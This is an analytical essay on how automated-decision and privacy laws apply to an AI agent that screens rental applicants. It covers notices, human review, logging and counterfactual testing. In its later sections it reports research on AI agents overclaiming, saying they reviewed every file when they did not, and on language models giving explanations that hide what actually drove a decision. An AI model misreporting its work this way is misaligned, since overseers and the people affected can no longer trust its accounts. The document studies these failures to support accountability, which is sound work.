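| 9 recommended and accepted | No, if the manager really considered them | Yes | Yes | Depends on the manager |
| 1 recommended and turned down | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
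| 1 chosen from the ranking instead | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

#### The 120 closed files

The company's best argument is that it decided nothing about these people, because they never finished applying. It could point to American credit law, which lets a lender stop considering an incomplete application after a proper warning and treats that separately from a refusal.

The argument is stronger for some of the files than for others. Suppose 85 of the 120 applicants never replied to the agent's request, and 35 sent something the agent considered inadequate, such as a bank statement instead of a payslip. For those 35, the agent judged evidence, and its judgement ended the application. All four wordings very likely cover that, though South Africa's rule also requires profiling.

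The other 85 are harder to classify under Colorado law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, clerical uses do not materially influence a decision. The act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, but only if they neither generate an inference about the person nor materially influence the decision or the process behind it. Closing a file does influence the process, so the company would have to argue that the closure was clerical. A closure under a fixed rule, such as "close after 14 days without a reply", might qualify. The company's argument would be weaker if the agent chose the deadline itself, or sent reminders to some people but not others.

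This dispute is unlikely to arise under Australia's wording, because an organisation only has to describe the closures as a kind of decision, without separating the 85 from the 35.

#### The 269 nobody opened

For this group, lawyers could disagree about which step was the decision. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) refers to *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a 1990 High Court case on judicial review. In judicial review, a decision is generally something practically final or operative. If a court in Quebec or South Korea reasoned the same way, the decision to refuse the 269 applicants would be the manager's choice of the tenth tenant, because until then any of them could still have got a flat. The company would say that the refusals were not solely automated because a person made that choice.

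The better answer, as under Brazil's rule, is that the manager took no real part in refusing people whose files were never opened. European law offers some support, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Courts outside the EU need not follow that ruling, but lawyers will cite it in countries whose laws borrow from the European model.

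Colorado's act avoids the problem because it lists ranking people and "constraining" a decision as examples of how an output affects an outcome. In California, the company could say that its manager understood the ranking, read all of it and had authority to depart from it. But the regulations also require the manager to analyse any other relevant information, which for these applicants was in the unopened files.

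A company that wanted to avoid the "solely automated" laws could have the manager open all 269 files. That would take about 22 hours at five minutes per file, or about four and a half hours at one minute per file. Five minutes per file would be a genuine review. One minute might be too, depending on what a person can do in that time with the software's output already on the screen.

#### The 11 the manager saw

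The "solely automated" laws probably do not cover these applicants, as long as the manager did more than click a button. In Australia, the privacy policy has to cover all of them. Human involvement does not by itself take a decision outside the Australian duty, according to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* and HopgoodGanim Lawyers.

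The applicant the manager turned down is a different case, because the agent had recommended this person. Colorado's draft presumption of material influence would not apply, since the manager went against the agent's output. A lawyer for the applicant could reply that the agent's ranking also put forward the person who got the flat. That did influence the result, but it is a weak basis for a claim, and only the manager knows most of what this applicant would want to find out.

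The nine accepted applicants had no adverse outcome, so Colorado law entitles them to notice beforehand but not to an explanation. In California, their rights depend on whether the manager analysed each file or approved the agent's choices as a matter of course. The manager changed one recommendation in ten, which could fit either.

### How often people follow a recommendation

Experiments on automated advice help show when approval is more than a formality. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students carry out a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that flagged events and some without. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or gave wrong advice. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, students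 followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

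| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists could interpret the output, had the primary evidence and were free to disagree, which is close to California's three conditions for human involvement. A wrong suggestion still cut their accuracy by almost half. A business can therefore satisfy the California test even if the software largely shapes the manager's judgement.

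Hiring is closer to the letting example. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, using recommendations from a simulated AI system. With no recommendations, or racially neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations were artificial and the participants were not filling real jobs, so the exact figure may not carry over to a workplace. Still, reviewers who showed no preference of their own adopted the system's, which is what a rule based on human involvement is supposed to prevent.

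Not all the evidence shows that people defer more to machines than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than they followed the same prediction from a human expert. This is good evidence against special deference to software, but it does not make a manager's approval any more independent. A manager who tends to accept advice from any source will still tend to accept the software's, and the refused applicant still needs to know what that advice was.

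#### Measuring a reviewer

IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Both figures are easy to collect, but the override rate can mislead. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two managers each override eight, a rate of 8%. One catches a mistake every time. The other barely reads the files and overrides recommendations at random to look diligent, catching fewer than one mistake on average.

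Response times reveal the most cursory reviews. A manager who clears 280 files in 40 minutes spends about nine seconds on each, which isn't enough time to read a payslip. But someone can spend five minutes on a file and then accept the recommendation out of habit.

The company can test the manager's review directly, as in the radiology experiment, by adding invented files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the manager's queue and counting how many the manager catches. This harms no real applicant and gives the company a figure it can show a regulator. If the manager catches 15 of 20, the approval is a meaningful check. If the manager catches three, the company should assume that the software is making these decisions, regardless of how its procedures describe them.

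### Hard cases

#### A step that matters only in sequence

Suppose the agent notes that a freelancer's income "varies", so it asks for twelve months of bank statements instead of a payslip, and gives the freelancer the same seven days as everyone else. The freelancer sends eleven statements, and the agent closes the file. The note, the request and the deadline would each look reasonable alone.

Small effects can also add up when no single step is decisive. If four choices each reduce an applicant's chance of getting a flat by 15%, the chance falls to 0.85⁴, or about 52% of what it was. A lawyer who examined the choices separately might dismiss each as minor and conclude that the software had little influence, even though it nearly halved the applicant's chance.

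Colorado's definition makes that error a little easier to make, because it refers to "an ADMT output" in the singular. But the closure or ranking at the end of the chain is also an output, and it plainly affects the result. For all four wordings, it is safest to test the whole chain first and examine single steps only to explain the result. The early steps matter most in that explanation, because "one statement missing" would be true but would leave out the more useful reason, the note about the freelancer's income.

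#### An omission

An agent can harm someone by doing nothing. Suppose its supplier limits how long it can run, and it reaches the limit after ranking 260 of the 280 complete files. The other 20 applicants are not ranked, and they don't get a letter or a flat.

In Australia, the omission is fairly clearly covered, because refusing or failing to decide counts as deciding, and the program's "failing to do a thing" counts as well. Elsewhere the company has better arguments. Quebec's rule concerns decisions based on automated processing, and the software never processed these files. Colorado's definition covers a "decision, determination, or action" but doesn't mention omissions. The applicants could answer that the company acted when it let the flats to other people, using a ranking that left the applicants out.

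A smaller omission is failing to look for evidence. For example, the agent might read a court record but never contact the previous landlord, who would have given an excellent reference. This seldom changes whether a law applies, because the resulting ranking is usually covered anyway. But it can greatly affect the result, and no log will show it unless the company records which available sources the agent did not consult. To catch cases like the 20 unranked people, the company should compare the list of applicants with the list of results after every run, and treat anyone missing from the results as refused by the software.

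#### A task split among several agents

IMDA describes three common arrangements of agents. Agents can work in sequence, each passing its output to the next. A supervising agent can direct specialist agents, calling them as tools. Or agents can work at the same time in a "swarm", handing tasks to one another as needed.

Suppose the letting company replaces its agent with one that checks papers, one that searches records and one that ranks applicants. If a lawyer assessed them separately, the records agent might seem to fall outside most laws because it only fetches information. A company could then keep dividing the work until no agent was a key factor in any decision. The lawyer should instead treat the agents as one system, because the duties fall on the organisation that decides about the applicant, however many programs it uses. A supervising agent that checks the others' work does not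 count as human involvement.

In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, notes that several narrowly focused agents may be more accurate than one. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that this design can also make it much harder to understand what data the system uses and where it makes decisions. One agent may also invent a fact and pass it to the next, which treats it as a record. In the letting example, the ranking agent might mark someone down for an eviction that the records agent made up. The list of decision points should therefore include each handover between agents.

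The agents may come from different suppliers. Under the Australian issues paper, organisations should check how third-party products make or assist decisions, both when buying them and afterwards. Colorado puts duties on the maker of a component designed for covered decisions, but exempts a maker that has no actual knowledge that its component is in a covered system. In that case, the letting company would still owe its applicants notices, but would have less information to put in them.

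#### A tool chosen while the agent is running

A "computer use" agent, which operates a browser much as a person does, isn't limited to tools the company selected. IMDA notes that this greatly widens what it can reach and do. If asked to check an applicant's references, it might find a background-check website and buy a report, or write its own formula to estimate whether the applicant can afford the rent.

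Under the Australian test, the company must have "arranged for" the program, and an employer arranges for a chatbot's use in performance assessments merely by permitting it. By analogy, a company that gives its agent a browser and a budget has arranged for what the agent does with them, even if the company never chose the website. To avoid this, an organisation has to restrict the agent's permissions.

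A company may also argue that the tool itself is exempt, since Colorado's act exempts databases, calculators and search, among other things. A court would be unlikely to let the company describe a refusal as a database result when an agent chose the database, read the entry and ranked the person on it. The fraud prevention exemption is stronger because it covers activities relating to the technologies used to prevent fraud, expressly including identity verification. If the agent decides on its own to run an identity check and closes the file when the check fails, the company may owe the applicant nothing under the act. Explaining the closure would still be wise, because identity checks fail for innocent reasons, such as a recent change of name, that only the applicant can point out.

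#### An agent acting for the applicant

Some applicants will have AI agents too. Suppose a flat-hunting service offers one that finds flats, completes the forms and answers questions. The AI agent misreads the letting agent's request and sends the wrong document, and the letting agent then closes the applicant's file.

The letting company has the same duties when the applicant uses an agent. The company's software still ended the application, and the ICO is clear that agents are not legal entities and that organisations cannot pass responsibility to them. If the applicant's agent instead withdraws the application because it has chosen another flat, the letting company has made no decision, and the applicant has to take the matter up with the flat-hunting service.

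That service may have duties of its own, because its agent affects the person's access to housing when it chooses which flats to apply for, much as the job site in the OAIC's example affected the engineer who never saw the vacancy. An Australian service would have reason to describe this in its privacy policy. In Colorado, the exemptions for search and product recommendations would probably cover the choice. The ICO says members of the public are unlikely to know enough to supervise such agents, which is a reason for suppliers to take more responsibility.

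It is also unclear whether a notice read only by the applicant's agent counts as notice to the applicant. Colorado requires the deployer to give the notice to "a consumer". A cautious company would also send it to the applicant's own email address.

### Whether neutral wording already covers agents

Regulators mostly think these rules can cover agents without a new law. In Australia, for example, "computer program" has a broad meaning that already includes agents. The ICO accepts that agents may use personal information in ways nobody foresaw, but holds that organisations' obligations "remain the same". On this view, agents make compliance harder but don't change who has to comply. Defenders of neutral wording also argue that a definition tied to one generation of technology soon goes out of date. For example, a rule written for scorecards in 1974 would have missed most of what lenders use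 now.

The opposing view is that these laws assume an identifiable decision, which a multi-step process may not contain. Binns and Veale (2021) made this argument about the European rule in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, before today's agents existed. They argue that an organisation can involve people adequately in general and still leave some individuals entirely to software. Automation at an early stage can also rule out results that a person might have chosen later, and a law that concentrates on the last step draws attention away from the earlier ones. The letting example has all of these features. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can interpret the rule's wording clearly and consistently.

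The Governance Institute of Australia raised a different complaint, that neutral wording covers too much, and asked the OAIC to cover only software that works autonomously for people. However, its formal recommendation would cover programs that work autonomously "or on behalf of humans". Because of the "or", the recommendation could include even a spreadsheet formula, which arguably acts on behalf of the person who wrote it. This suggests that a definition limited to agents is hard to draft.

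European lawmakers have hardly addressed this question. *Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view* (Zhang and Maharjan, 2026) reviewed 24 EU documents on AI from 2024 and 2025 and found the first formal mention of agentic AI in October 2025. Zhang and Maharjan consider the ambiguity a problem for anyone who has to comply. Supporters of technology-neutral wording would reply that a law can cover agents without naming them.

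The disagreement depends on whether applying a law requires identifying a single act as the decision. The "solely automated" laws require this, because nobody can tell whether a person took part in a decision without first knowing which act was the decision. That is why the company has an argument about the 269 unopened files in Quebec. Binns and Veale's objection is strong there but much weaker in Colorado, where an output only has to affect the outcome, and in Australia, where a program only has to do something substantially and directly related to the decision. Several steps can meet either of these tests at once, regardless of which came last.

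Even when no single step explains a result, the law still has something to apply to, because each applicant either got a flat or did not, and the company knows on what date. Legislatures with a "solely automated" rule could give rights to anyone who is refused after a process in which no person considered their case. Deployers can apply the same test now. The letting company would then treat all 389 people whose files nobody opened as covered, without having to settle which step was the decision.

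## Writing a notice for an agent whose steps are not fixed in advance

If the letting company treats all 389 unseen refusals as covered, it has to tell applicants about the agent before the agent decides on their applications. The agent chooses what to look up case by case, so before any applications arrive, the company has to write one notice that will be true of all 400.

### Which personal information to list

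Listing only the information requested on the application form is easiest, but the notice becomes inaccurate as soon as the agent consults another source, such as a court record. The phrase "any information available to us" is always accurate, but it doesn't tell applicants what information they could check or correct.

The better starting point is what the agent can reach. The company lists each tool and the kinds of personal information it can return, then compares the list with the logs. Suppose the logs for the 280 complete applications show that the agent read court records for 28 people, contacted the previous landlords of 9 and opened 1 person's social media page. A notice listing only the usual sources would omit all three, though any of them may have led to someone being refused a flat. The company can write that the software checks court records "for some applicants", which is true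 whether or not the agent checked a particular applicant's records.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives "credit score", "medical or health information" and "criminal history" as examples of sufficient detail. These examples apply to what a refused person can ask for afterwards, but they are a sensible standard for the earlier notice too. "Financial information" would be too broad.

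Drafters can easily miss information that the agent produces itself. Australia's Privacy Act counts opinions about people as personal information, which would include the agent's note that a freelancer's income "varies". Uploaded documents can also contain more than the company asked for. A bank statement sent as proof of income may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union, and all of it goes into the model's input. Beside the upload button, the company can invite applicants to black out payments unrelated to rent or income.

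### How to name the decisions

Australian organisations must list the decisions that software makes alone separately from those it helps a person make. Each entry should state the effect on the applicant. "Closing your application if a document is missing" is clearer than "application triage", which few applicants would guess includes refusing them.

According to ALFA International, a network of law firms, software used in Australian tenancy applications may fall within the duty if it filters out an applicant, ranks applicants in a way that materially affects whether anyone considers them, or makes a recommendation that substantially influences the final choice. The letting agent does all three, so the company needs an entry for each.

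The ranking is hard to classify because lawyers could dispute whether the software alone refused the 269 people whose files the manager never opened. In the notice beside the application form, the company can avoid the dispute by saying that a manager opens the recommended applications and rarely any others. In the Australian privacy policy, it has to choose which list these refusals go on, and I would put them among the decisions software makes alone. If that is wrong, the company has overstated the software's role, which does applicants little harm.

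### Describing how it works without a formula

California no longer requires businesses to explain the logic of the technology in the notice they give before using it, according to National Law Review. That requirement would have been very hard to meet. Businesses must still explain the logic to a person who later asks for access, and the notice must describe how the software processes personal information to make the decision.

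For an agent, the company can state exactly the goal, the criteria in its instructions, the actions it can take without approval, and the point at which a person reviews its work. The company should also say that the order of the steps, the records consulted and the weight given to each fact vary. It should avoid sentences that suit a scorecard, such as "we assess every application in the same way", because they are probably false for an agent.

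A statistic can make the human role much clearer. Colorado's draft lets deployers add statistics to the explanation after a refusal, such as the most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each. The letting company could do the same beforehand by stating that its manager opened 11 of 400 applications. The figure needs a date, because the next round will differ.

### Three specimens

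The letting company could put any of these beside its application form. The first is too vague:

> We may use automated tools, including artificial intelligence, to help us process your application. These tools may use information that you provide or that we obtain elsewhere. Our privacy policy has more information.

An engineer might write this one, which is too technical:

> An LLM agent (release 4.2, temperature 0) processes applications using a tool that extracts information from documents, a court-records service and another company's risk service. It adds what it retrieves to the text the model works from, and ranks candidates by comparing them two at a time. It does not send applications below the cut-off for further review.

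The last would inform an applicant, in about 200 words:

> We use AI software to help choose our tenants. It checks that your application is complete, ranks it against the others and recommends tenants to a manager, who rarely opens any other applications. In March 2026 we had 400 applications for 10 flats, and the manager opened 11. If a document is missing, the software will email you. If you don't send it within 14 days, the software will close your application without anyone looking at it. The software uses your income, job, rental history and references, and reads the documents you send. For some people, it also checks court records of evictions. It uses a tenant score that we buy from another company. It cannot search the web or social media. It looks for people who can afford the rent and have paid on time before. There is no fixed points system, and your result also depends on who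 else applies. You can ask for a member of staff to assess your application instead, using the same criteria. You can also ask what information the software used about you and what it recommended. You can do either through the link below or by calling our office, and asking will not count against you.

| Content rule | Vague | Technical | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: kinds of personal information | No | Partly | Yes |
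| Australia: decisions made alone, and decisions assisted | No | No | Yes |
| California: purpose, information, output and human role | No | Partly | Yes |
| California: opt-out, access and no retaliation | No | No | Yes |
| Colorado: clear statement that software will be used in the decision | Nearly | Not in plain language | Yes |
| Colorado: how to get more information | Yes, if the policy contains it | No | Yes |

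The vague notice comes close to complying with Colorado law, which requires a deployer to state that it "used or will use" the technology in a decision affecting the person. Changing "may use" to "will use", and "process your application" to "choose our tenants", would probably be enough, because the law doesn't require most of the detail until after a refusal.

The technical notice has the opposite fault, because its last sentence states the most important fact, that nobody will read most of the applications, in words few applicants would understand. Colorado's draft rules would require deployers to avoid technical jargon in every notice, write in the languages they normally use with customers, and make the text readable on a phone.

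Even the informative version needs some changes. An Australian company must put the content in its privacy policy, along with any other significant decisions its software makes or helps make. A Californian company that offers an appeal instead of an opt-out would rewrite the final paragraph. The software's name, version and developer can go on the linked page, since few applicants could use them before a decision.

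### Limiting the tools so that the notice stays true

The statement "It cannot search the web or social media" is true only if the company blocks those searches in the software around the agent. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough, because the agent may not follow it every time.

Some commercial products already work much like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which businesses set up by filling in templates. Breeze Agents work mainly on the customer's own databases and tools, within limits set by tool permissions and user roles. A deployer can largely compile its list of personal information from those permissions. Agents that operate a web browser are much harder to describe. A company that vetted tenants with one could hardly name its sources more precisely than "websites".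 Two of the five browser agents in the index also give the user no way to step in during a task.

The limits on what an agent can use may also loosen over time. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, so a colleague may be able to add a source without thinking of the notice. The simplest safeguard is to have the same person approve new tools and the wording of the notice.

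Confining an agent sometimes leaves it with worse evidence. Suppose the court search returns a possible match for 20 of the 280 applicants because someone else has the same name. An agent with web access might clear up most of these, but the confined agent has to leave them to staff, who need five hours at 15 minutes each. That is a small amount of extra work for letting 10 flats. The drawback would be much greater for a recruiter who wants an agent to follow unexpected leads to a rare specialist.

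A company can also let the agent propose a new source, as long as a person approves it and the applicant is told before the agent uses it. This keeps the notice accurate but delays every case in which the agent proposes a source. For housing, credit and most jobs, a closed list of sources is better, because the applicant could not have foreseen or corrected most of the evidence it excludes.

### When a change calls for a new notice

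The OAIC requires privacy policies to be up to date, and under Colorado's draft rules a notice must be accurate and not misleading. Neither regulator lists which changes to an agent call for new wording. A workable test is to check, after each change, whether every sentence in the notice is still true and whether an applicant would now want to know anything else.

| Change | What to check | New notice? |
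|---|---|---|
| Prompt reworded for clarity | Whether test results stay the same | Normally no |
| Prompt now favours people who will stay longer | Criteria | Yes |
| New source, such as a credit file | Information used | Yes, before first use |
| Time to reply cut from 14 days to 7 | Deadline | Yes |
| Agent can refuse people without the manager | Human role | Yes, before first use |
| Newer model, same prompt and tools | Results and records consulted | Only if tests show a real shift |

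The last case is the hardest, because the company may not know that the model has changed. Colorado's act helps a little by requiring developers to tell deployers about a "material update", which can include new model parameters or default settings if the developer should know that they are likely to affect the results materially. Release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them. Under the draft rules, a company that builds its product on someone else's language model must also obtain the original developer's documentation, as far as it reasonably can, and pass it on. But Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's product selects its model automatically, and no developer will report a change that the letting company makes to its own prompt. The act also does not require deployers to tell applicants about updates.

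The company can test a new model on old applications. It should first run the old model twice to see how much an agent's results vary without any change. Suppose 12 of 200 applications come out differently. If the new model's results differ from the old model's on 15, the change is close to ordinary variation. If they differ on 50, a quarter of the applicants would have had another result, and the company needs to find out why before it decides whether its description still holds. It may find, for example, that the new model checks court records for nearly everyone.

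If the company adds a source after 150 people have applied, those people have seen only the old notice. The company should either finish their applications on the old settings or write to them before using the new source. It should also store each dated notice with the model version, prompt and tool list in use at the time.

### What developers publish about their agents

A deployer can describe only what it knows, and developers publish unevenly. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of the 30 agents. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do and little about how they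 managed the risks.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the later index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave that to the business customer. This evidence is limited because the researchers relied on public material and did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers provided substantive comments. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as tenant selection, and stops at the end of 2025.

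Its findings on records may matter most to someone drafting a notice. Ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions, but for many of the enterprise products the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. The letting company should ask for a trace before buying an agent, because without one it could not compare its list of personal information with what the agent opened.

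### Who reads the notice

Most people probably won't read the notice. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network. About 74% skipped its privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. 98% of participants missed terms that included giving up a first-born child as payment.

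Better-designed privacy notices have had mixed results. In a study of 764 people, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (*Standardizing Privacy Notices*, 2010) found that standardised tables and short texts helped people find information faster and more accurately than ordinary privacy policies did. But Ben-Shahar and Chilton (*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016) found that simplified notices and warning labels had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they were willing to reveal. Perhaps a good format mostly helps people who are already looking for an answer.

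None of the four studies used a notice about automated decisions. Flat-hunters may read more carefully than software shoppers because they have more at stake, but they are also less free to go elsewhere if they dislike what they read. The company can still put each fact where it is needed. For example, the 14-day limit belongs in both the notice and the email that asks for the missing payslip.

These findings support the serious objection that each sentence added to a notice, even an accurate one, makes the others less likely to be read. An adult reads about 300 words in 73 seconds. The informative specimen can be read in that time, but if the company added every data source, the model version and the test results, many readers would stop before the sentence about closed applications.

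The usual reply, as with Australia's privacy policies, is that regulators, journalists and tenants' groups read these texts too. These readers need detail that an applicant would skip. For the agent index, for example, a small team read what developers had published about 30 agents and found gaps that few customers would have noticed.

Each argument is right about its own readers, so the company should write both a short notice beside the form and a full, dated page behind a link. The risk is that it will move unwelcome facts to the full page, which few applicants open. The short notice therefore has to include anything that could make an applicant lose the flat, such as the deadline or the manager's habit of opening only the recommended files.

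## Explaining one person's outcome and reviewing it

A notice beside the application form has to suit all 400 applicants. One of them now writes to the letting company to ask why they didn't get a flat. The agent ranked this applicant fourteenth of the 280 with complete files, four places too low to be recommended, and the manager never opened the file. The company instructed the agent to prefer people who earn at least three times the rent. The rent is $1,050 a month, so the threshold is $3,150, and the agent put this applicant's income at $3,000.

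The company can look for an explanation in the reasons the agent gave, the log of what it did, or the results of rerunning it with one fact changed. The explanation has to be true, whichever law gives the applicant a right to it.

### The reasons the agent gives

Next to the applicant's name, the agent wrote that they had spent a short time in their current job and that other applicants had stronger references. The company could quickly copy this into a letter. But a language model generates reasons the same way it generates any other text, so it can give a plausible reason for refusing a tenant whether or not that reason affected the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the result.

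One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it before. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was only 35.5% when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer.

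These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in an earlier test by other researchers and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Judging the same cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Many models write a long working text before their final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the working text mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, while the final answer mentioned it about 28.6% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 such cases, the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer. A company that saves only the agent's final note therefore keeps the less informative part of the record.

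Hiring experiments come closer to the letting example, and their results are worse. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the candidate's name. Once the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers searched the models' stated reasons and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which one model reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned the signal.

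The stated reasons in such cases may be real. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model assess résumés hundreds of times under different names and measured how each kind of sentence in its reasoning affected the decision. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made refusal more likely. On average, 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's race and gender came through differences in which remarks the model made. If the letting agent works in a similar way, the applicant's short time in the job may have counted against them, while the agent ignored the same fact in someone else's file. A letter giving that reason would be accurate but would not disclose the unequal treatment.

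Two papers are more optimistic. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical test, whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. It covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, and a model's explanation of itself helped more than one written by a different, stronger model. But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the similar case wrong. On a task about people's incomes, these badly misleading explanations were most common where the two cases differed in education or occupation, which are the sort of facts a landlord would want explained.

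Minnesota's law lets people ask what they could have done to get a different result, and models are especially bad at answering that question. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000, then name a change that would reverse the prediction. The suggested changes worked 97% of the time but were often far bigger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, their suggestions succeeded only 36% of the time. An applicant who followed such advice might change jobs and still get the same result. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* and found that larger models do better. They also found that asking a model to identify its key reasons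 first made its explanations look more like a person's but less faithful.

Asking the agent to explain the decision again weeks later doesn't help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different explanations for the same input, so the company would get a newly written reason rather than a record of the old one. The reasons the agent wrote at the time are useful as a list of things to check.

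### What the log has to hold

An agent's report of its own work is a poor substitute for a log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some of that is summarising, since the typical session had 59 actions. But if the letting agent writes that it considered all the applicant's references, only the log will show whether it opened them.

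| What to record | Entry for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time each arrived | Application form, two references, a payslip for $1,500 |
| Tool calls and their exact results | Document reader returned "$1,500"; court search found nothing; tenant score 71 |
| The agent's own text, including its working | "Income $3,000 a month"; "short time in current job" |
| Instructions in force | Prefer an income of at least three times the rent |
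| Versions | Model, tools and tenant score used that day |
| The other candidates | The 279 other files, as they stood at the ranking |
| Human changes | Manager replaced one recommended applicant; name, time and reason |

The log should keep the tool results apart from the agent's own text. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on this distinction. The software goes through a log step by step, lists what the agent treated as settled, and looks for a tool result or a passage of the agent's text that supports each item. Here it would find that the $1,500 came from the payslip, while the $3,000 appears only in the agent's notes. Human judges rated the resulting explanations as more faithful to the log than those from a model told only to explain it. The method does not check whether the agent's answer was right.

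It is easy to lose track of which version of a model made a decision. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used an address that always pointed to a model's latest release, and did not record which release answered in its main runs. A separate test the same day suggested that one release had answered throughout. A letting company that gets a complaint six months later won't be able to check which release it used, so it should call a fixed version or save the version number that comes back with each reply.

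*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the record should be chronological and tamper-evident, so any later alteration leaves a trace. It notes that no single organisation controls a language model's whole history. The letting company can log its own prompt but not what the model's developer changed in training.

Even a perfect log would only partly answer the applicant's question. It would show that the agent's input included "$3,000" when it ranked the files and that its instructions contained a rule about income, but not whether the ranking depended on either. Unlike a scorecard, the log contains no weights, and its record of the agent comparing 280 people may be one long block of text followed by a list of names.

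### Twenty runs with one fact changed

The company can test whether income mattered by rerunning the ranking with a different income. It takes the saved state from just before the ranking, including all 280 files and the results the tools returned, and runs the ranking 20 times. Then it changes the applicant's income to $3,200, slightly above the threshold, everywhere the figure appears, and runs the ranking 20 more times. If the company changed the figure in the note but not in a summary of the payslip, the agent might mark the applicant down for the contradiction. Each run starts without the earlier answers, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to be swayed by it. The live tools stay switched off so that the test doesn't send emails or buy reports.

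| Income in the file | Recommended | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| $3,200 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

The last column gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, which is wide with 20 runs. The observed gap between the two versions is 45 percentage points, but an underlying gap of anywhere from about 14 to 66 points would fit. Income very probably made a difference. If it made none, the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 1 in 100, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

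Twenty runs are too few to detect a weaker effect reliably. The company also tests the reason the agent gave, by lengthening the applicant's time in the job, and gets 8 recommendations in 20. That could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence either way on whether time in the job mattered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, the company would need about 160 runs of each version. Testing many facts also raises the risk of a false positive. If the company tested ten facts that made no difference, there would be up to a 10% chance that at least one of them showed a gap that chance alone would produce one time in 100.

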